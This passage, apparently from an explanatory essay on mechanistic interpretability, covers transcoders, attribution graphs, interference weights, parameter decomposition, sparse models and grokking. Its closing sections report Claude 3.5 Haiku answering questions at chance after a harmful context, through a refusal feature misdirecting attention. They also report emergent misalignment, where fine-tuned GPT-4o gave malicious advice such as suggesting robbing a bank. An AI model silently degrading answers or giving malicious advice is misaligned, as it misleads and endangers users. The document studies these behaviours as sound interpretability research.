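Average scores also barely reflect rare abilities. A replacement model that lost a skill needed on one token in 10,000, but was otherwise perfect, would still match the original on 99.99% of tokens. Training does little to prevent such a loss, because a rarely needed latent barely improves the average reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs tended to miss rare concepts.

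Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. In the graph, latents related to refusal were active just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't explain how the model had recognised the request. They point out that the prompt was very unlike the text on which they had trained the transcoder. This is a serious problem if the graph is meant to explain behaviour on unusual inputs.

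The error also varies across layers. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen the same number of latents, the transcoder missed 5–12% of the variation in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer. Dividing the latents more flexibly among the layers reduced the error in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Doubling the dictionary's size reduced the overall error by about 11%, so removing most of the error would require an enormous dictionary.

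Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much a replacement changes the model's predictions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built a substitute for the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B from the model's own neurons, keeping only the strongest activations and training a linear correction to the result. It reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's output.

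But Marks and colleagues' circuits stopped working properly without the residual stream's error terms, so the error can't all be harmless noise. It probably includes concepts too rare to have their own latents, and structure that a sparse sum represents badly, such as the curved surfaces that SAEs cut into pieces. These experiments don't distinguish between these two sources.

### What frozen attention leaves out

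An attention head computes which earlier tokens to attend to, then copies information from them. Freezing the attention patterns makes the graph linear, but the graph then includes the copied information without explaining why the head attended to those tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, where the model predicts "Sally". The graph has a direct path from the first "Sally" to the answer. This path is correct but unhelpful, because it doesn't show that the model read that token because it came after an earlier "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to a latent on option B that is active on correct answers, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the correct year.

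Attention needs a different kind of edge because it depends on pairs. Before the head turns its scores into a pattern, the score between two tokens is approximately a sum of terms of the form

strength of latent i on the reading token × strength of latent j on the earlier token × weight for the pair

In the Aunt Sally example, one latent could mean "this word is Aunt" and the other "the previous word was Aunt". Neither contributes to this term without the other, as in the AND example from the additivity tests. If 100 latents are active on each token, each head has 10,000 such pairs for every pair of tokens. The computation may also be spread over several heads, so studying one head could be misleading. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a July 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, explains attention patterns through such interactions and adds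 them to attribution graphs.

The standard graph also omits inactive latents. In Haiku, latents for familiar people suppress a group of "can't answer" latents. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, this group stays off, so it doesn't appear in the graph even though its being off matters for the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found this suppression by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. That works if researchers already suspect which comparison to make, but searching millions of inactive latents for the few that matter is much harder.

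### The right output by another route

Even a substitute with no reconstruction error on its training data might not compute the output in the way the network does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, produced a clear case with a network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It does this with two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

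A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these two latents for each number. When Olah then made the list (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) appear in 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra latent for it. The original network has no such unit and processes the list like any other, but the extra latent makes the transcoder sparser because one latent activates instead of three.

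In a simplified version, the extra latent has strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds that strength to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated list its strength is 1, so the outputs are correct. If we raise the first number to 1.1, the network returns 1.1, 1 and 1, but the latent's strength is now 1.1, so the substitute returns 1.1 for all three. The substitute matches the network on the training data, but each of these outputs depends on all three numbers.

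Olah therefore tried training the transcoder to match the original network's Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This removed the memorised latent, but some of the other latents remained slightly wrong. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doesn't think a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition in the original network probably adds small slopes that aren't worth copying.

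Shabalin and Piotrowski found that at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. Nearly all of that agreement came from latents that closely resembled single neurons. The remaining latents alone reached a cosine of only about 0.05, and they were less likely to reappear when training started from a different random seed. In late layers, the neuron-like latents made up more than half of all latent activity in many of the transcoders studied.

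This is some evidence against the idea that transcoders find better parts than neurons. But the other latents aren't useless. For example, many responded to specific two-word phrases, which almost no single neuron did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these phrases as units. They also tested only small changes to the input, so a latent could still predict the effects of larger changes.

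Cross-layer transcoders can also match a network's outputs while misrepresenting how it computes them. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a network that takes four inputs and outputs yes if the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder produced the right outputs, but its first-layer latents detected whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, replacing the two-step computation with a lookup table. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it increases little when an already active latent also writes to later layers.

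In the Dallas example, this kind of mistake would hide the Texas step rather than create it, so it gives no reason to doubt that step. But it makes the shortcut from Dallas to Austin harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised the link or the transcoder may have merged two steps into one.

### Replications and fuller replacements

Other groups have reproduced the basic method. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small reached 59% token accuracy with an average of 79 active latents. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe a joint project in which researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind replicated and extended the work. Anthropic has also open-sourced its graph-building tools.

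Goodfire chose a task that other researchers had already explained in terms of neurons. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first. The transcoder had latents that promoted larger numbers, which fits the earlier explanation. Unlike the neurons, however, some of the most influential latents didn't adjust to the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the war had started in 1790. Goodfire suggests that this latent may make more sense together with the others than alone, but the difference between the latents and the neurons remains unexplained.

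Two papers from 2026 extend the method to other kinds of network. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* replaces every MLP in a model that handles both images and text, and uses error nodes for what the transcoders miss. *DifFRACT* replaces all 32 MLPs of an image generator at every step of producing a picture. In one generator, FLUX.1[dev], the normalised error was 0.04–0.23 in the part that processes the image and at most 0.029 in the part that processes the text. With the same training settings, another generator had lower errors on images but needed up to 2,986 active latents per token, compared with at most 584 in FLUX.1[dev].

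These projects replace all the MLPs but keep the original attention layers, as Zhuo and colleagues' replacement for Qwen does. They are still some way from a network made entirely of understandable parts.

### From one prompt to others

An attribution graph describes one prompt. On another prompt, different latents are active, the attention patterns change and the error nodes hold different vectors. Lindsey and colleagues therefore present their findings as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts, without claiming to know how common it is. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

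Prompts that look alike can also activate different latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Researchers can group such latents by hand under a label like "say during", but a group chosen from one prompt may leave out latents that do the same job on the next.

Goodfire's experiment had the same difficulty. Goodfire picked latents from the graph for the war that began in 1711 and then studied them on about a hundred starting years. One latent contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, so the graph for 1711 included a part of the mechanism that is absent for most other years.

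More graphs can show whether a pattern repeats. The Oakland graph had the same layout as the Dallas graph, with California in place of Texas, and the successful swap between them suggests that they share the later steps. But even two hundred prompts wouldn't establish a rule for every input. The direct weight between two latents is a more promising basis for such a rule, because it depends only on the latents' own vectors and so is the same on every prompt.

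## Reading rules that hold in every context from the weights

The fixed weight between two transcoder latents is an example of a virtual weight, which gives the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. The network's raw weights connect neurons and coordinates of the stream, but virtual weights can connect whatever units researchers want to study, such as tokens, latents and output scores. If one unit adds the vector d to the stream, and a later unit measures how well the stream matches the vector r, then

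virtual weight = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + r₃d₃ + …

A complete table of virtual weights would list every direct connection in the network. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that Anthropic's researchers turned to attribution graphs for single prompts largely because many of those connections make no sense.

### Connections that the network never needed

Suppose a network has to complete "New York", "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles", but its residual stream has only two dimensions. Each first word writes a vector of two numbers, and each second word has a vector that measures how well the stream matches it. Multiplying them gives the virtual weights:

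| First word | "York" (2, −1) | "Francisco" (−1, 2) | "Angeles" (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| "San" (0, 1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| "Los" (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The right word always gets the highest score, so the network makes no mistakes. But "New" also promotes "Angeles". Unwanted connections like this are unavoidable because the stream has only two dimensions. The vector for "Los" is the sum of the vectors for "New" and "San", so the last number in each column has to be the sum of the two above it. A table with 2 for the right words and 0 everywhere else would break that rule. Other vectors would give other unwanted numbers, but three vectors in two dimensions are always linearly dependent, so no choice of vectors gives that table.

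When features share a narrow space, the connections between them have to share it too, which Olah and colleagues call weight superposition. The unwanted connections are called interference weights, and there are two main ways to define them. The first defines interference as the difference between a weight and the value it would have in a network with enough room. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. These definitions can disagree, because a useful weight can still be larger or smaller than it would be in a network with enough room.

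To see what interference looks like after training, Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network that squeezes 100 features through 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic toy network, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so size alone could not fully separate them. They present these results as preliminary.

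### When a fixed rule depends on the other words

Attention causes a separate difficulty, even in a network with no interference. In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described one-layer transformers without MLPs as a combination of bigram and skip-trigram tables. Bigram tables score the next token from the current one, and skip-trigram tables also use one earlier token. For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" more likely. Researchers can compute both kinds of table from the weights without running the model, so the model seemed fully readable.

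Other researchers objected that such a transformer can do things no table of skip-trigrams can. Suppose a language has only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the letter after Q. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which A, B, C and D favour T over F. Skip-trigrams add these amounts, so the right answers require

a + c > 0, b + d > 0, a + d < 0 and b + c < 0

The first two conditions make a + b + c + d positive and the last two make it negative, so no table works.

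Two attention heads can solve the problem. A head divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens, so more attention to one token means less for the others. One head attends to B whenever it is present and copies nothing from it. If the string starts with A instead, the head attends to C or D, and promotes T after C and F after D. The other head handles strings that start with B in the same way, with the answers reversed. "C promotes T" is a fixed entry in the table for the head that handles A, but it has an effect only when B is absent.

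Something similar could happen in ordinary text. A head might suggest related nouns in news articles but be effectively switched off in code, because it attends to programming keywords whenever they appear and copies nothing from them. Someone who read only its entries for nouns would miss this.

One of the original authors welcomed the example, but described it as competition between skip-trigrams. Proteins have fixed tendencies to bind to each other, and one that binds strongly can block another. Likewise, the entries in the table are fixed, but a reader has to work out which will dominate in a given text. That seems a fair defence of the tables, although it means giving up the idea that each entry can be understood alone. In informal checks, skip-trigrams described trained models only moderately well.

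The two sides also disagreed about how much an explanation should depend on data. The critics thought a model's internals were too closely tied to its training text to understand without it. The original author worried more about explanations that hold only on narrow data. By studying only arithmetic expressions, the author had once developed a promising account of how a language model does arithmetic. On the full range of text, most of the parts involved turned out to do other things too, often as their main function.

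### A small model with 331 million connections

In August 2026, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic published the most thorough attempt so far to read a trained language model this way. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines the one-layer model that completes ACETYLCHOLINE. The model has 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The researchers left out the usual rescaling of the stream so that every route through the model would be a fixed product of matrices.

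They described the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and added back its error. Then they computed the virtual weights between tokens, positions in the text, latents and output scores, with separate tables for each of the four attention heads. The direct table from tokens and positions to output scores alone has 5,120 × 4,096 entries, or about 21 million. The tables contain about 331 million virtual weights in total, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

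The final "E" of ACETYLCHOLINE comes after the token "IN". But on the direct route, the largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The other routes compensate by strongly suppressing "utions".

Since size is a poor guide, the researchers scored each virtual weight in two other ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to a token's score, it is

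effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability the model gives the token. Suppose a weight of 2 comes from a source of strength 1. If p is 0.5, the weight contributes 0.5 to the average. If p is 0.0001, it contributes only about 0.0002, because pushing up a token that has almost no chance barely changes the prediction. The weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When sorted by effectiveness, the top two are for "T" and "E", which are plausible continuations.

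A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when it is removed, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness. A weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so the researchers averaged over a billion tokens. They could do this only for a sample of the weights.

A latent's largest weights can be helpful or harmful. One latent for Chinese text had its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters, and these were very helpful. A latent for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to Arabic script, and these were harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list but left other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

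Even helpful weights can be hard to interpret one at a time. For example, no single weight would have revealed why another latent was active on newlines in code. Its direct weight from the newline token was only weakly positive. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, and attention almost exactly cancelled them. The latent relied mostly on attention to detect code, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens kept it from activating on them.

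### Removing the useless weights still leaves too many

Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. Harmful weights were common but had small effects.

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), which means the right token typically got about 1% less probability. Removing 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats. Removing 99%, which would leave about as many weights as the original model had, seriously damaged the predictions.

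A better measure wouldn't help much, because so many of the weights are useful. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Some of these estimates could be noise, but the clearly helpful weights alone made up tens of percent of the sample, which corresponds to tens of millions in the full model.

Fewer weights are needed if small contributions don't matter. About 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. Preserving 99% of the helpfulness takes 13.6% of the weights. These estimates add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, so they may be wrong about removing millions together, because the effects of single ablations often don't add up.

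Turner and his colleagues attribute the size of a token-to-token table to the choice of units. If 2,000 tokens can end a word and another 2,000 can begin one, the table needs four million entries to record that word endings come before word beginnings. With one unit for each group, the same rule needs a single connection, plus 4,000 to record which tokens belong to which group. If the model follows many rules like this, better units could make the table much smaller. But nobody has found such units, and the model may have no short description.

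The difficulty also grows quickly with size. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, which makes 900 trillion ordered pairs. Many pairs never matter, because the two latents are never active together in millions of tokens of text. Finding the pairs that matter would still require shortcuts, since testing every weight takes too long even in the tiny model.

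### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition looks for better units in the weights. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simpler matrices in many ways, and the aim is to find a sum whose parts correspond to separate jobs. In May 2026, the company Goodfire published a method called VPD, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used to split a small language model. They write each matrix as

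W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + remainder

Each term is a rank-one piece that measures how far the activation points along v and adds a proportional amount of u to the output. Singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, but its pieces must be at right angles to each other and can't outnumber the matrix's dimensions. VPD has neither restriction, so it can separate mechanisms that are in superposition. Unlike singular value decomposition, it also chooses pieces by their effect on the network's output.

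Training has four goals. The pieces should add up to the original weights, with as small a remainder as possible. Each token should need as few pieces as possible. Removing any combination of the pieces a token doesn't need should leave the output the same. And each piece should do as little as possible, so the method penalises pieces that many tokens need.

A network with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, shows why researchers test every combination of pieces. We could split the weight into 2 + 2 − 2 and claim that the first piece handles the input 1 and the second handles the input 3. Each of these pieces gives the right answer when it is the only one left, even though the network applies the same rule to both inputs. But if we keep both positive pieces, the weight becomes 4 and both answers are wrong. We can rule out false splits like this by requiring that the answer stay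 the same whichever unneeded pieces we remove. This requirement also lets researchers combine explanations, because the pieces needed on one prompt shouldn't change the answer on another.

No one can test all the combinations, so during training a second network predicts how much each token needs each piece. VPD then removes random amounts of the unneeded pieces and searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

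### What the pieces do in a real model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used 9,972 pieces, of which about 205 were needed for an average token. The table shows the loss when different sets of pieces are kept, always without the remainder. The last column shows the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

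| Pieces left in place | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The supposedly unneeded pieces must still do something useful, because the model does worse without them. A deliberate search for damaging combinations produced predictions that differed from the original model's by 0.83 nats after 20 steps and 40.2 nats after 320. The decomposition therefore falls well short of its own standard. Bushnaq and colleagues want it to be more robust, but not completely robust, because an intensive search can also exploit harmless interference and make good explanations fail the test.

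Compared with transcoders for the same model's MLPs, VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts. This was partly because VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer's output. With the same objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, though its results depended less on the choice of objective. Its pieces were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders. They also didn't split when VPD was given eight times as much capacity, and the number in use stayed roughly constant, while larger transcoders kept learning narrower latents.

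VPD also works on attention layers, where it found functions that several heads share. In one case, a piece that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacted with a piece that responds to "it", making the model attend from the verb to "it", as in "it is". This happened even when "it" was in an earlier sentence and unrelated to the verb, so the model learned a simpler rule than the grammatical one.

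In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 59% after "lost". The researchers found six pieces that raised this to 90% by themselves. Some carried the information that a princess is female, and others responded to "lost" by making pronouns more likely. But when the researchers searched for combinations of the other pieces that would lower the probability, it fell below 0.05%. A more robust explanation needed 150 pieces, and even then the search lowered the probability to 44%. The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they leave out most of what normally keeps the model from predicting other words.

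*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also describes editing a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". The researchers replaced the piece's output vector with one that promotes "o", and the model began to predict surprised faces. They compared this edit with LoRA, a common way to train a small change to a model's weights. LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The edit shows that someone can use a piece's meaning to change the model predictably, but the researchers chose emoticons because the model had pieces devoted almost entirely to them.

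### What a sum of pieces may miss

The pieces are the same on every input, but the network's nonlinear neurons can make the effect of one piece depend on the others. Bushnaq and colleagues still trace these effects one prompt at a time. They have some early evidence that the interactions in MLPs are fairly simple, but don't yet have rules for them.

It is also uncertain whether a network's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that needs to double two features. It can store them in opposite directions along a single dimension and double both with one weight of 2. If that weight were the sum of two doubling mechanisms, it would be 4. Here the weight can be treated as one shared mechanism, but they think there are less tidy cases in which features share only part of a weight and there is no natural way to divide it.

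### Training a network with few weights

Another approach is to train a network with few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Leo Gao presents this approach in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* as a straightforward way to ensure that a model has no interference weights.

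Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed every other part of the model at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

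The circuit for quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quote mark has opened a string, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second, which determines the type of closing quote. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so someone could plausibly read it from the weights without knowing the task in advance.

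A circuit for closing nested lists allowed a stronger test. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets in ten tokens give 0.2, but two in forty give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 given by one bracket in ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A rule read from the weights ought to allow predictions like this one, about inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

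Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. They don't expect this method to produce a frontier model. They have also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. Changing the quote signal in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's choice of quote, but a similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

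### Small circuits that the network doesn't use

A bad extraction method can yield a misleading circuit even from a readable network. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that would perform an absurd task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. A sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

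In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can solve those by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits were choosing the opposite of the second name's gender, a shortcut the full model can't have been relying on.

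Drori blames the circuit search, not the sparse training. A search that removes most of a network can keep just those parts that happen to give the right answer once the rest are gone. The six pieces for the princess sentence had the same weakness. The prediction about long lists is more convincing than circuit size alone, because Gao and colleagues confirmed it in the complete model.

### Describing one weight at a time

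Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task at all. They removed a single weight, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to say when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the program said it should matter. A good program recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. To count as robust, a description also had to keep working on ten new samples of text:

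| Model | Nonzero weights with a robust description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the surviving weights still have no reliable description. Some may have a meaning that couldn't be expressed by the programs, which mostly used a few neighbouring tokens and couldn't check, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. Weights with larger effects passed more often, and in the sparse models about a quarter of them did.

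One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seemed to detect numbers, but its nine input weights had more specific roles. Some were for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their descriptions show when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also drew the new samples from the same kind of text, so a weight that works only on three-digit numbers in ordinary code could still have another role in text that the model rarely sees.

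## Explaining behaviour that no single feature shows

Even a correct description of every weight might not explain why a network suddenly improved during training, or why it began to give malicious advice. No single weight or feature shows behaviour like this, and people often call it emergent. They use the word in three senses:

- An ability emerges during training when a network does badly on new examples for a long time and then improves abruptly.
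- A behaviour emerges from training on something else when, for example, a model that has learned to write insecure code starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.
- A property of a whole emerges from its parts when it depends on how the parts are arranged.

Only dependence on arrangement directly concerns how features compose. Abrupt gains and unexpected side effects of training concern a network's history, and both could happen in a network whose features' effects simply add together.

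### When a sum of parts has to fail

In *Aggregativity* (1997), the philosopher William Wimsatt argues that a property can depend on the arrangement of the parts and still have an explanation in terms of them. He calls a property aggregative if the whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts, and sets four conditions. The weight of a brick wall meets all of them. Moving the bricks around doesn't change the weight, and removing some only reduces it. The total is the same whether we add up the weights brick by brick or row by row. No brick makes another heavier or lighter. The wall's ability to hold up a roof is not aggregative, because moving or removing a few bricks at the base can destroy it.

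A machine that adds 1 to a number and then doubles the result turns 3 into 8. Swapping the steps gives 7. Removing the addition lowers the output from 8 to 6, and removing the doubling lowers it from 8 to 4. These reductions total 6, but removing both steps lowers the output by only 5. The output isn't aggregative, yet anyone who knows the two steps and their order can predict it for every input.

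Adding up the separate effects of the parts cannot explain a behaviour when order matters or when parts strengthen or weaken each other's effects. A mechanism can still explain the behaviour if someone can state what each part does and how the parts are connected.

Wimsatt adds that a system may meet the conditions when divided one way but not another, which helps in choosing between divisions. Wimsatt later warns that people are easily fooled into thinking a system is aggregative, for instance by an approximation. SAE latents may be an example, since their effects usually added up better when researchers removed only half of each one.

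### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Small transformers that learn it from examples often show grokking. They memorise the training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly start getting them right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that such a network ends up with. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes it in steps, for numbers a and b and a modulus p:

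1. The embedding turns each number into an angle on a circle and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. For a, the angle is ωa, where ω is a whole number of turns divided by p. The network does this for several values of ω, called frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two angles, using identities such as cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).
3. The output matrix gives each possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), added up over the frequencies. The score is highest when c is the right answer.

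On a 12-hour clock, a frequency of one turn gives 30 degrees per hour. Nine is then at 270 degrees and five at 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. A second frequency could use 150 degrees per hour:

| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
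| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer leads the next-highest answer by only 0.13 with one frequency and by 1 with two. The modulus in these experiments was 113, where a single frequency would give a lead of about 0.0015, so the network needs several frequencies to answer confidently.

Swapping the two inputs doesn't change the answer, so the inputs meet one of Wimsatt's conditions for aggregativity, but their effects aren't additive. As with exclusive-or, knowing one input doesn't help predict the answer, so no sum of the inputs' separate effects could predict it. The frequencies meet the conditions much better because each adds its own cosine to the scores, so the network is aggregative in its frequencies but not in its inputs.

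Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the activations and weights and by ablating parts of the computation expressed as frequencies. They could then measure how much of the algorithm was present throughout training, and found three continuous phases, which they call memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the parts responsible for the abrupt gain form before the test loss falls sharply, but noise from the memorised answers masks their effect. The jump comes during cleanup, when training removes the memorising parts, so in this case a few features explain both the behaviour and why it appears abruptly.

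This success depended on analysing the network in a suitable basis. Networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the researchers' choice of frequencies, which suit addition. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of the same base. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. In a basis that follows these exponents, the embedding is sparse and the neurons fall into clear groups.

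The trigonometric algorithm also appears outside transformers that predict a token. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found much the same identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that models without attention can solve the task without these identities, so even on this task, correct answers aren't enough to identify the algorithm. Researchers also knew the mathematics of modular arithmetic before they examined the network, and nobody has a comparable theory of giving advice or writing a story.

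### Wrong answers after a harmful request

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in a setting closer to ordinary use (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2025). They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, whereas a model that deliberately chose the wrong answer every time would score 0%.

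Goel and colleagues first checked whether the harmful context had changed which answer the model represented as true. In 93% of cases, a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. They then checked whether the model selected the right option but a later layer reversed the choice. They found instead that the attention heads that normally copy the right option forward were often attending to the wrong one.

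These heads score pairs of features, one on the current token and one on an earlier token. Normally, a feature for needing an answer pairs with the "correct answer" feature and raises the score. Under a harmful request, a "refuse and redirect" feature on the current token also pairs with "harm detection" features on earlier tokens, which lowers the score. In one head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

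Steering against the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and steering only its input to some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well. Suppressing a refusal feature everywhere might make a model more compliant for many reasons, but the narrower intervention supports the proposed route through attention. It is also good evidence that the feature helps cause the wrong answers and doesn't just occur alongside them.

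The explanation is incomplete. Weakening the "harm detection" feature on the right option didn't reliably restore the right answers, although weakening either feature should help if harm detection and refusal work as a simple pair. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but required changes at more layers. Goel and colleagues suggest the model may detect harm with many features across many layers. They also found that the features' error terms interact with the refusal feature in ways they haven't characterised. The study is an early report and doesn't explain how the mechanism arose. The base model, before training as an assistant, got every question right even with the harmful statements.

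### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly. Jan Betley and others discovered it in 2025, when GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

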